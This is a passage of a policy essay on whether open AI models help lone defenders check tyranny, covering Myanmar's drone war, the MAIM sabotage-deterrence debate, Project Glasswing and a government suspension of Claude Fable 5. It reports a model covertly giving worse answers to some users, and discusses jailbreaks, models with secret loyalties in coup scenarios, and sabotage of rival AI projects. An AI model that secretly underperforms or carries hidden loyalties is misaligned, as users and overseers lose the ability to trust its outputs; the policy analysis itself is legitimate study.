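Drones explain only part of the army's recovery. The army introduced conscription in February 2024 and used more than 70,000 conscripts in its 2025 offensives. It also carried out far more airstrikes. ACLED recorded 197 in the first five months of 2023, 640 in the same months of 2024 and 1,134 in the same months of 2025. It recorded only about 570 drone strikes by the army in the whole war up to mid-2025. Those drone strikes killed at least 191 people, at least 158 of them civilians.

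The Star's *Junta regains ground with drones, 'human waves'* (2025) reports that the army still used conventional airstrikes more often than any other tactic that year, but increasingly guided them with surveillance drones. The army also began letting junior commanders request air support without a senior officer's approval. Drones therefore made the army's jets more useful, an advantage that rebel groups could not get by buying the same drones because they had no jets.

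China's government stayed fairly neutral after the coup, but it began to support the army when it feared that a collapse would endanger its pipelines and other investments. It pressed the armed groups along its border to sign ceasefires and stop selling ammunition to the rest of the resistance. The MNDAA signed a ceasefire in January 2025, after securing its home region, and later returned the city of Lashio, whose capture had been one of the greatest victories of the war.

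ISP-Myanmar's *MAF's Offensives Expand into FDI Territories* (2026), a bulletin from a Burmese research institute, counts 101 towns the army has lost since the coup. The army took back four in 2024, ten in 2025 and eight in the first half of 2026. It recovered 19 of these 22 towns by force and the other three, including Lashio, through Chinese mediation.

Analysts do not quantify how much drones contributed. Arnold attributes the army's gains in 2025 to the use of drones throughout its field units and better coordination of infantry, artillery and aircraft. He thinks conscripts and foreign support made the offensives possible. Political analysts who spoke to the Burmese news agency DMG (2026) linked the army's recapture of towns to Chinese intervention and weakening unity among the resistance groups. Drones probably mattered more to the resistance's advance than to the army's recovery, because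 the resistance had no other aircraft.

### The war in late 2026

Min Aung Hlaing, the general who led the coup, is now president. His military-backed government took office in April 2026 after a disputed election and announced a plan for 100 days of peace talks. Thirteen ethnic armed organizations took part, but none was fighting the army at the time, according to ACLED's *Myanmar outlook* (2026).

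The army has continued to advance in some places. In November, state media reported that it had captured a regional headquarters of the National Unity Government and ten other bases in the south. ABC News' *Myanmar army seizes key resistance HQ and bases held by opposition* (2026) notes that nobody could independently confirm this claim, though nobody had challenged it. But the army had made little progress three months into its counteroffensive in the western state of Rakhine, where its main opponent is the Arakan Army, as Myanmar Now's *Three months into its all-out counteroffensive, the Myanmar junta makes little headway* (2026) reported on 4 December.

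The army is also much better at retaking towns than the land around them. By ISP-Myanmar's count, it has retaken 22 towns, more than a fifth of those it lost, but less than 9% of the lost territory. In May 2026, ISP-Myanmar's *Resistance Forces' Control Areas Expanded After Operation 1027* (2026) still put 39% of the country outside the army's control. ACLED, which counts about 27 recaptured towns, expected the army to keep the upper hand for the next six months but not to win decisively.

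The army's advantage in drones isn't secure either. Burma News International's *Arakan Army Uses Electronic Warfare to Neutralize Junta Drones in Magway Region* reports that in September 2026 the Arakan Army brought down army drones carrying food and ammunition to a besieged base. A well-funded ethnic army can learn to jam drones too, but many smaller groups can't afford to.

### How far the comparison with open models goes

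Myanmar's resistance gained an early advantage because it adopted drones faster, although the army had more money and had owned drones for years. The army set up its drone directorate about two and a half years after the first reported resistance strike, in December 2021. Once it took cheap drones seriously, it could buy thousands and jam the resistance's drones. Open AI models could follow the same pattern. Dissidents might find good uses for a new model before officials do, but the government could then run the same model on far more computers.

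The dissidents might get a shorter head start with AI, or none. Myanmar's army ignored cheap drones because it had jets, but governments have not ignored AI. Arnold reports that Chinese companies have already supplied the army with AI-enabled cameras, facial recognition and tools for intercepting communications. The army would also get a newly published model on the same day as everyone else, without negotiating a purchase of thousands of machines.

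Unlike drones, model weights can spread without a supply line. A group with $50,000 could buy 16 agricultural drones in 2023 but only eight in 2025, and it had to replace every one it lost. One downloaded copy of a model could serve every group in the country, because people can pass it on by memory stick and it doesn't wear out. If China had published a model and later regretted it, closing the border would not have stopped the model from spreading, and a jammer can't disable a model that runs on a laptop.

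But nobody can copy the chips that run large models. They have to cross a border, and they need a steady supply of electricity, which is hard to provide in a war zone. A government that can stop drone parts at the border can stop servers too. Burmese groups also depend on developers to keep publishing new models. If China told the makers of Qwen, the model that NRK used, to stop, the groups could keep the versions they had, but these would gradually fall behind the army's.

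An open model might have helped the resistance most in 2021 and 2022, when young people from the cities were learning to fight from online videos and downloaded manuals. It could have translated the manuals and answered questions, which would have helped groups without an experienced teacher. It might also have helped them plan supplies. It could not have provided the ammunition they lacked, or given the MNDAA a reason to keep fighting after China demanded a ceasefire.

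### Whether a region counts as one defender

By late 2025 the Arakan Army controlled nearly all of Rakhine, according to ACLED's *Ahead of elections, Myanmar's military capitalizes on foreign support*. To a general in the capital, it looks like a lone defender that can resist a state, because it has one leadership and has held out against a much larger army.

Inside Rakhine, though, it consists of thousands of people who obey orders, share supplies and risk their lives for one another. They were acting together before they had drones, so their success is weak evidence against the claim that protection takes many people, and could equally support it.

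Counting regions can make resistance look like a best-shot good even when it depends on many people acting together. Suppose that ten regions each have an independent 5% chance of organising an effective resistance. The chance that at least one does is about 40% (1 − 0.95^10). If a region needs 10,000 people to act together, the 5% is the chance that they manage it, so it already includes that threshold. An open model would raise the 5% only if it helped the 10,000 to organise or reduced the number needed.

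Myanmar suggests that "many people" need not mean most of the country, since the people of one region can resist an army for years without waiting for everyone else. This matters if AI lets a small, well-organised region do work that used to require a large population, but drones haven't come close to doing that for either side. Arnold points out that drones can't replace the soldiers the army needs to hold the land it has lost, and the same is true for its opponents.

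The regions also depend on one another. Operation 1027 succeeded partly because the army had to fight in so many places, and ceasefires have since reduced this advantage. ACLED reports that the army has moved battalions from areas with ceasefires towards central Myanmar, where many of the newer groups fight independently. Their independence helped them experiment with drones, but the briefing note *Drone warfare and technological change in Myanmar* finds that it also fragmented their command.

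A ceasefire may be sensible for the region that signs it. The MNDAA had already won the territory it wanted and could not easily defy China. It was much like the islander on Anarchia who builds a dyke around her own land, except that its ceasefire freed the junta's soldiers to attack the MNDAA's neighbours.

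## A rival state as the check

China could make an armed group in Myanmar hand back a city because it had far more money, trade and weapons to offer or withhold than any of the groups along its border. A rival state is the strongest candidate for a lone defender because it can train its own AI models, spy on another government and break into its computers. It might use these abilities to stop another state from dominating the world, to weaken a tyranny's hold on its own people, or to shelter and inform the tyranny's opponents. A state that can do one of these may be no help with the others.

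### Sabotage before anyone wins

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that if one state were close to gaining sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project first, a situation the paper calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The paper defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that controlled it alone might invent weapons that defeat everyone else's nuclear forces. The clearest trigger for sabotage would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research by themselves and could turn a small lead into an enormous one.

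*Superintelligence Strategy* describes how rivals could stop a state from gaining dominance through AI. They could start by covertly spoiling its training runs, then move on to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and, finally, attacks on targets unrelated to AI. The threat of these attacks is meant to deter every state from seeking dominance in the first place. To make this arrangement safer, the paper recommends that governments tell each other what would provoke an attack, allow inspections, and build data centres far from cities.

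The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubts that the comparison holds, partly because a victim may not know who sabotaged it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM works by pre-emption, so it doesn't need reliable retaliation. They add that anyone who expects their project to be sabotaged has reason to hold back, whoever the saboteur might be.

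One capable rival is enough because, if it wrecks the project, no other country needs to act. Suppose rival *i* has a chance *s*ᵢ of stopping the project, independently of the others. The project then survives with probability (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)…(1 − *s*ₙ). A single rival with an 80% chance of success leaves the project a 20% chance of survival. Adding five weaker rivals with a 5% chance each would lower that only to about 15%. Sabotage is a best-shot good, meaning that nearly all the protection comes from the strongest rival.

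One rival is also enough to start a war by mistake. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each rival has a 2% chance per year of attacking a harmless project. The chance of at least one mistaken attack in ten years is then 18% with one rival and 70% with six. Having many would-be saboteurs could therefore make the world more dangerous without protecting it much better.

### How a rival would know when to attack

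A saboteur has to see what the other side is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which American spies notice that China is stockpiling advanced chips, and Washington attacks what turns out to be a national cloud computing service. Spies could also miss a real threat. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had needed much less computing power than they expected, so counting chips and data centres would not have warned them. Better spying could cause trouble too, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress can probably also steal it.

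*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that a state that waits for fully automated research before reacting would be acting very late. A government could also approach full automation in small steps, none of which looks worth a war. Inspections would help, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to obtain them by threatening sabotage. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't detect without inspections.

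Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most forecasts a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also say a threat need not be precise. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying exactly what would provoke one, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Their answer is only partly convincing, because everybody would notice a national blackout, but outsiders may not see a company automating research on its own computers.

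Open weights help a rival state a little, because downloading and testing a published model is easier than infiltrating the laboratory that built it. But a government that wanted to dominate the world is unlikely to publish its best model.

### Whether sabotage can stop a project

Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, doubts that the threat is credible. He argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think the targets are more fragile, because the largest data centres give off too much heat to be built underground easily, security at most laboratories is poor, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

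MIRI accepts that sabotage would do damage but expects it to delay an AI programme rather than defeat it. Developers watch training closely and can go back to a saved copy if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In war games about superintelligence, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other, which slowed both programmes but did not stop them.

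How much the delay matters depends on how quickly the attacker can strike again. If each attack destroys *L* months of a project's work and attacks come every *T* months, the project advances at about 1 − *L*/*T* of its normal speed. Losing three months of work every four months would slow it to a quarter of that speed. To stop it completely, the attacker has to destroy work at least as fast as the project does it. This is demanding, because an attack that uses up a secret software flaw may be hard to repeat.

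Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. Protecting a project from sabotage diverts money and effort from research, and a government that ignores every warning shows its rivals what it intends. Those rivals would have more time and better information, but they would still need a way to win before the project finished.

### The danger of attacking first

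*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper from December 2025, uses a simple model to explain why a race to human-level AI might be less stable than a nuclear stand-off. Let *V* be the value of victory in a nuclear war, *I* the cost of attacking, *D* the damage from retaliation, and *π* the chance that a first strike destroys all the enemy's weapons before they can be used. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows that a first strike is worthwhile only if

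*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I* > 0, which gives *V* > (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*.

If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, victory has to be worth more than 12 to justify a strike with a 90% chance of success, and more than 910 to justify one with a 10% chance. As long as retaliation is nearly certain, waiting is the better choice. The paper assumes that the loser of the AI race ends up with almost nothing and can't retaliate. If the winner loses control of its AI, the loser suffers too. Waiting is therefore no longer safe, and a state that fears losing has to act before the race is over.

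In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) nevertheless doubt that the United States or China would go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think something similar could happen if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way.

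Mazarr worries most that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia and be ready to attack on ambiguous evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the race itself creates this danger and that MAIM gives states a way to manage it. They are probably right that governments would consider sabotage even if no one had named it, but it doesn't follow that announcing the threat makes them calmer.

Mazarr would prefer the two governments to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while dispersing and protecting their own. Frelinger and Mueller also want to make AI infrastructure more resilient (*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, 2026). Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single breakthrough lets one country dominate. If so, a rival can prevent domination by keeping up. But if one state leaps ahead, well-protected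 data centres will make that state much harder to stop.

Even if MAIM worked perfectly, it would leave tyrants in charge at home. A government that gave up on superintelligence could still use the AI it already had to jail its critics. The threat of sabotage also applies to democracies, since China would have as much reason to sabotage an American bid for dominance as the United States would have to sabotage a Chinese one.

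### Amodei's case for staying ahead

Dario Amodei wants the United States to stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI. In the reply to the July 2026 letter that Anthropic published, he argues that China can't overtake the United States without American chips, because it makes few advanced chips itself and more powerful models need more computing power. He says distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the best American ones, but not past them, so he considers chip controls the most efficient way to deal with the danger.

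Such a lead would protect other countries more than it would help people in China. Repression at home doesn't require the world's best model. The facial recognition that seems to have reduced unrest in Chinese cities dates from before 2020. A chip shortage might limit how many conversations the police could analyse at once, but a model a few months behind can still pick out a dissident's messages.

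This plan is also in tension with MAIM. Amodei wants a lead that authoritarian rivals can't close, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage such a lead. Hendrycks and Khoja write that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia.

### If the leading state becomes the tyranny

A more serious objection is that the leading democracy might not stay democratic. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out in Forethought's paper on coups that if AI gives one country extreme dominance, whoever seizes power there could end up controlling the rest of the world. A democracy's lead protects people only as long as the democracy lasts, and the bigger the lead, the less anyone outside the country can do if its democracy fails.

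They also expect fewer projects to remain at the frontier, because training costs are rising, governments may merge companies into one national programme, and automated research could let the leader pull away. Davidson puts a 40% chance on software improvements alone producing three years of progress at recent rates within the first four months after AI takes over AI research. A leader could then extend its advantage by buying up chips, sabotaging competitors, or lobbying for rules that hold them back.

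A single project is especially dangerous because nobody else would have the expertise to check its models for secret loyalties, and the army and the civil service would depend on it. In one of the paper's scenarios, the head of such a project eventually surrounds the White House with robots secretly loyal to him. To prevent this, the paper recommends giving several independent groups access to the strongest capabilities.

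The number of projects might grow instead. Only four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, but more than twenty have done so since. DeepSeek showed that a company can come close to the frontier with relatively little computing power, and spies may steal what companies don't publish.

Suppose any state with frontier AI has a 5% chance of falling to a coup. If only one state has frontier AI, the chance of a tyranny with no capable opponent is 5%. If two states have equally good AI and their risks are independent, the chance that both fall is only 0.25%, but the chance that at least one falls is nearly 10%. A second capable state therefore makes an AI-enabled tyranny more likely somewhere, but makes one without a capable opponent much less likely. If both armies bought their robots from the same supplier, much of this benefit would be lost, because one secret loyalty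 built into the robots could capture both armies.

The surviving state would also have to be willing to act. Davidson and colleagues note that outside powers could stop coup leaders in one country from making their rule permanent, but that governments might instead sign treaties not to interfere with each other. If AI enforced those treaties, they could last as long as the regimes they protected.

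### What West German television did in East Germany

A rival state can also help a tyranny's opponents without attacking anyone. Most of the lone defenders in earlier cases relied on a foreign country for safety. The Cyber Partisans mostly live outside Belarus, and González went to Spain. Between 1963 and 1989, West Germany paid East Germany more than three billion marks to release over 33,000 political prisoners. They might otherwise have spent years in prison, but the payments also gave a government short of foreign currency a profitable way to get rid of its critics.

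West Germany also broadcast television that most East Germans could watch, including detailed political programmes about East Germany. Many scholars assumed that these broadcasts had weakened the communist government. Kern and Hainmueller (2009) tested this assumption in *Opium for the Masses*. They made use of the fact that hills and distance kept the signal out of most of the district around Dresden.

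They compared places rather than viewers with non-viewers, because people who disliked the government may have been keener to watch. An East German research institute had questioned 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, in eight districts between November 1988 and February 1989. To encourage honest answers, it had them put unmarked questionnaires in a sealed urn. In the Dresden district, 64% said they never watched West German television, against 2% in the other seven. Dresden was otherwise similar to the other districts, and East Germans moved so rarely that few can have left to get a better signal.

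The simplest version of the method takes the difference in support for the government between places and divides it by the difference in the share of people who watched. Kern and Hainmueller estimate that 62% of respondents watched if they could get the signal and didn't if they couldn't. So if average support were 0.13 points higher outside Dresden, the effect of watching on those people would be 0.13/0.62, or about 0.21 points.

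Television increased support for the government. It made people more likely to say that they believed in Marxism-Leninism, felt attached to East Germany and agreed with how the state used its power. The effects were about 0.2 to 0.26 points on a four-point scale, which Kern and Hainmueller describe as an increase of 11% to 15%. These effects don't appear in a simple comparison of viewers with non-viewers, whose answers were almost the same.

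The best explanation is that people watched for entertainment. Television raised their satisfaction with how they could spend their free time by 0.4 points on a five-point scale. It may also have made West Germany less appealing to some of them by showing crime and unemployment there, but that effect was smaller and not statistically significant.

Other records support this. In 1988, people in the Dresden district applied to leave the country at more than twice the average rate, even though applicants risked losing their jobs. Within the district, counties without the signal had about 6 applications a year per 1,000 residents, compared with fewer than 3 in counties with at least partial reception. Officials in one small town reported that every applicant had withdrawn after residents put up an illegal satellite dish. In August 1988 the country's leaders legalised almost all private dishes.

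The survey covered young people and measured what they thought of the government, not whether they would protest. East Germans brought the government down the following year. Television might have helped them by showing that other cities were already protesting, but Kern argues that it did not in a later article, summarised in The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011).

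Open AI models could have a similar effect in a dictatorship. If an uncensored model made someone's life more pleasant by providing games and companionship, she might mind the government less. A model can answer questions that a broadcaster never thought of, so it has more to offer people who are already curious. But the Beijing students ignored their free access to foreign news, which suggests that many people won't be curious.

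### Whether open models can make a middle power a rival

A middle power, such as Canada, Poland or Singapore, has money and skilled people but no frontier AI laboratory. Open models spare it the cost of training its own. Without them, it could still catch up eventually, because the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was falling about threefold a year in 2025. Davidson and colleagues thought less wealthy developers could often match the frontier one or two years later. If open models are about six months behind the frontier, they save a middle power perhaps six to eighteen months.

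That could be useful for defending hospitals against hackers or investigating a foreign government's propaganda. It would be much less useful in an intelligence explosion, where the leader might make three years of progress in four months.

Computing power is the bigger obstacle. In a 2025 survey by the research group Epoch AI, the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing power, China had 15%, and everyone else had 10%. A country with 1% could run one copy of a model for every 75 the United States could. It would also have to buy most of its chips from American companies that manufacture them in Taiwan. Chip controls like those Amodei wants for China could leave a middle power with excellent models but too few chips to run them.

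Many countries would depend on China for the models as well. In November 2025 Singapore's national AI programme released a version of its model for South-East Asian languages built on Alibaba's Qwen, after using American models for earlier versions. If China stopped its companies from publishing new models, Singapore, like the resistance in Myanmar, would be left with ageing ones.

A state can reduce this dependence if it has enough money. In September 2025 a university in Abu Dhabi published K2 Think, a reasoning model it had built on Qwen, and three months later it published a larger model that it had trained from scratch. Building on Qwen gave it a useful model in the meantime. But Abu Dhabi is the capital of the United Arab Emirates, which keeps Ahmed Mansoor in prison. There is no evidence that the Emirati police use either model, but open weights would not stop them. A published model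 strengthens every government that can afford to run it, including both tyrannies and the states that want to check them.

For a middle power that wants to stop a bid for world domination, an open model may matter less than a place in the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Netherlands could slow a rival's AI programme far more by refusing to sell or service these machines than by downloading Qwen, although the effect would take time and the United States would put heavy pressure on the Netherlands whether or not it refused. Hendrycks and colleagues, who rely on rivals to prevent domination, oppose publishing the weights of models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction.

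Open models seem most useful to a middle power that wants to shelter a tyranny's opponents. It doesn't need the most capable models for this. With a few dozen servers, it could let exiled journalists search leaked documents under its own privacy laws, without asking an American or Chinese company for permission. The journalists would then depend on their host, whose interests may change. In 1983 and 1984, West Germany was still paying East Germany to free prisoners, but it also guaranteed almost two billion marks in bank loans that helped East Germany avoid default, because it wanted easier travel for divided families and a stable neighbour. The United States likewise had its own aims when it removed Maduro. Rival states can do things that no journalist or hacker could, but they decide how long to help the tyranny's opponents.

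## Giving access to chosen defenders instead of everyone

If one capable defender is enough to check a tyrant, it is hard to see why everyone needs the model. A developer could keep the weights closed and give its strongest model to a few trustworthy defenders under agreed conditions, an arrangement called selected access. People who wanted to cause a catastrophe would not get a copy. The idea that one defender is enough seemed to support open weights, but it is then a reason to keep them closed.

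In the earlier example, fifty defenders had a 92% chance of exposing an abuse. If each of them also had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk from all fifty would be 0.005%. Giving the model to a million people would raise that risk to 63% and add at most 8 percentage points to the chance of exposure. This is a strong argument for limiting access to chosen defenders, but it assumes that somebody can identify the right fifty and is willing to give them access.

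### A head start against attackers

The most developed version of the argument comes from cybersecurity. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) point out that AI can already find software flaws faster than people can fix them. If defenders get a model some months before attackers do, they can repair the most important programs in time. Ee and Kraprayoon call this "differential access" because it aims to widen the gap between what defenders and attackers can do. They admit that everyone else waits longer for a useful model and that outsiders can't check what the developer says about it.

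A head start probably helps defenders more against hackers than against tyrants. Once programmers have fixed a flaw and users have installed the fix, it doesn't matter much if attackers get the same model later. A journalist who exposes one abuse has to start again on the next, and by then the ruler may have the model too.

### Who got into Project Glasswing

The best-known example of selective access began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public.

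Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model, but the announcement doesn't name them. The partners were to use the model for defence and share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that look after open-source software.

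Anthropic chose the first organisations to get access, but in April the White House opposed its plan to add about 70 more, according to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic to give them access.

On 2 June, after weeks of talks with its partners and the government, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. Many ran power, water, healthcare or communications systems, or supplied software to those who did. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any of these organisations could be catastrophic, and for most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

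### Many flaws, few fixes

By June the original partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Repairs have been much slower, at least as far as outsiders can see. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, examines Anthropic's public record of flaws in open-source software. Of 37,966 findings, Anthropic had published details of 7,349 and marked only 217 as fixed. It had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

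These figures understate the project's results. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, points out that the public record leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Nobody outside those companies can count these flaws, so the project's overall success is still unclear.

The backlog does show a limit of selected access, though. A few partners with a strong model can find flaws for everyone, but thousands of maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to check and repair them. Ee and Kraprayoon similarly point out that hospitals and water companies often lack the staff to use a powerful model even if somebody gives them one. They want governments to pay for engineers to work inside such organisations.

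### Newsrooms, courts and legislatures

Anthropic chose Glasswing's partners to protect software. None of the partners named at the launch is a newsroom, court, legislature or human rights group, and there is no public evidence that any such institution has comparable access. A few could be among the unnamed organisations, but only if they maintain important software or infrastructure.

CyberScoop reports that Anthropic demonstrated Mythos to members of the US House Homeland Security Committee in a closed briefing. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were both working to get their models to federal agencies. The executive branch was therefore on its way to using the models, while the legislators who are supposed to oversee it had been shown a demonstration of one.

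In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a larger scheme with three levels of access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says that universities, non-profits and individuals can apply for the lowest level, which covers work such as analysing malicious software. This level might suit the Citizen Lab, which exposed Pegasus. But approval normally covers only an organisation's own systems and independent research into flaws, so the lab might need separate permission to examine a dissident's phone. The Cyber Partisans could not qualify, because the rules require authorisation for hacking tests and forbid the mass destruction of data.

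Journalists could do some of their work without access to the restricted model, Mythos 5. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards. A reporter who wanted to search leaked contracts could pay to use Fable like anyone else. The restrictions mainly affected people who needed to analyse spyware or test a network's security, because Fable passed many such requests to a weaker model.

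### Sharing access to protect democratic government

To make a coup harder, Forethought wants developers to share their strongest capabilities with several independent groups, and to disclose how they use their computing power and what their models can do. It also wants governments to build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive, buy military AI from more than one provider, and make sure no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup.

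Who should get access depends on the purpose of giving it. A bank and a chip maker can help repair the world's software, but they have little authority to stop a president from breaking the law. A programme meant to prevent a coup would have to include people with that authority, such as legislators and judges, along with their technical staff and some people who don't depend on the government for contracts.

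*Rapid fire governance*, an essay on adapting democracy to AI, goes further and proposes that Congress should be able to read all inputs and outputs of the executive's AI, and quickly cut off payment for its computing power if it finds unconstitutional behaviour. This would give Congress proof and a means of acting on it, which Venezuela's opposition lacked. It would also expose many secrets to anyone who infiltrated Congress. A writer for Tech Policy Press wants public funding to guarantee every American some use of AI, which would help people who can't pay but leave them dependent on the government.

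Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards on the way to seizing power, but it expects some to be harder to remove, including technically enforced limits on what a government may do with a model. A dispute in 2026 showed how much pressure a government can apply to a company that sets such limits. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (Axios, 2026) reports that the White House was negotiating to use Mythos in federal agencies at the same time.

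### Picking the right defender in advance

Even someone who chooses defenders honestly may overlook the people who turn out to matter. Channel N was too small for Montesinos to worry about, and Li Ying was a painter. Andres Freund, who found the XZ backdoor, was not a security researcher, although he might have had access through his employer, Microsoft.

Suppose that 10,000 people and groups want access to a model, and 20 of them could use it to do something important against a particular ruler. If the chooser can't tell which 20 and admits 200 applicants at random, the chance of including at least one of them is about 33% (1 − 0.98^20). Admitting 1,200 raises the chance to about 92%. That is still far short of giving everyone access, so the chooser's ignorance alone doesn't rule out selected access. Bias is a bigger problem. If the ruler can veto all 20, the chance is zero however many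 others are admitted.

*Proposal*, a forum post, recommends giving a standing group of organisations two or three months with each new model. One critic objected in the comments that people count as trustworthy when powerful institutions vouch for them, so governments and their contractors would pass the test while many of the people they spy on would not. The critic added that skilled attackers would put more effort into getting past the checks than busy defenders would. The post's author replied that a few dozen organisations are much easier to watch for misuse than the whole world.

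Giving access only to chosen defenders does make monitoring easier, but dissidents fear being monitored. Anthropic's verification scheme requires individuals to show a government photo ID and may also require a live selfie. Anthropic keeps their data unless they have an exemption, and it can withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. These are sensible precautions against criminals, but they also create a list of names and a record of what each person asked, both of which a government could demand.

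A provider can also weaken a model without telling the user. When Fable 5 came out, it could give worse answers to people who seemed to be using it to build competing AI systems, and they had no way of knowing. After complaints, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make these limits visible. There is no sign that Anthropic did anything similar to journalists, but a reporter might never find out if their model became worse at reading one company's accounts.

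Someone other than the developer could choose the defenders. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually run projects like Glasswing. *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* proposes an industry-wide self-regulatory body with legal power over its members, but warns that a badly designed one could become a cartel. Such a body would make it harder for a single company to abuse its position, but it would help less against a government that could give orders to all the companies at once.

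### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company had no immediate, reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes Fable as a product for hundreds of millions of people.

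The order was an export control, a restriction on supplying technology to foreigners. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed it came from the Commerce Department. The administration feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, meaning trick them into ignoring their safeguards. Its concern followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack.

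Anthropic thought this was a poor reason to withdraw the model. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test.

Many of the people who lost access were defenders. More than a hundred technology and security executives complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. The Washington Post reported that House members of both parties also asked what analysis officials had done before imposing the order.

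On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies on a government list. One critic quoted by Hiru News complained that "no one knows how these companies are picked". The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable returned worldwide the next day, but some of Glasswing's foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos.

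In return, DW reports, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with officials on rules for future models and report malicious activity to the government. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic also promised officials early access to its most advanced models. It added a filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report but also blocked harmless requests more often.

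There is no evidence that the government was trying to silence its critics. It gave a security reason and reversed its decision in less than three weeks. But a government with worse motives could use the same power without convincing Anthropic that the order was justified. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to avoid a long fight, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position might turn away controversial users before anyone orders it to.

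A dissident with an open model on her own computer would have noticed nothing on 12 June. Granier attributes this in *The Kill Switch Was the Preview* to the difference between a service, which a government can order a company to switch off, and a file, which people can copy. An open model might have been good enough for the task in Amazon's report, but it would not have replaced Mythos for someone who needed the strongest model to find flaws that others missed.

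### Open weights, selected access or several providers

A defender might also protect herself by using closed models from several companies, so that if one refuses her, she can use another. The table compares this with the other two arrangements.

| | Open weights | Selected access | Several independent providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can lose access | Nobody who has a copy, though new versions may stop coming | Any user, at any time | Only someone whom every provider refuses |
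| How strong the model is | Some months behind, and further behind on a laptop | The strongest available | Close to the strongest, but with safeguards |
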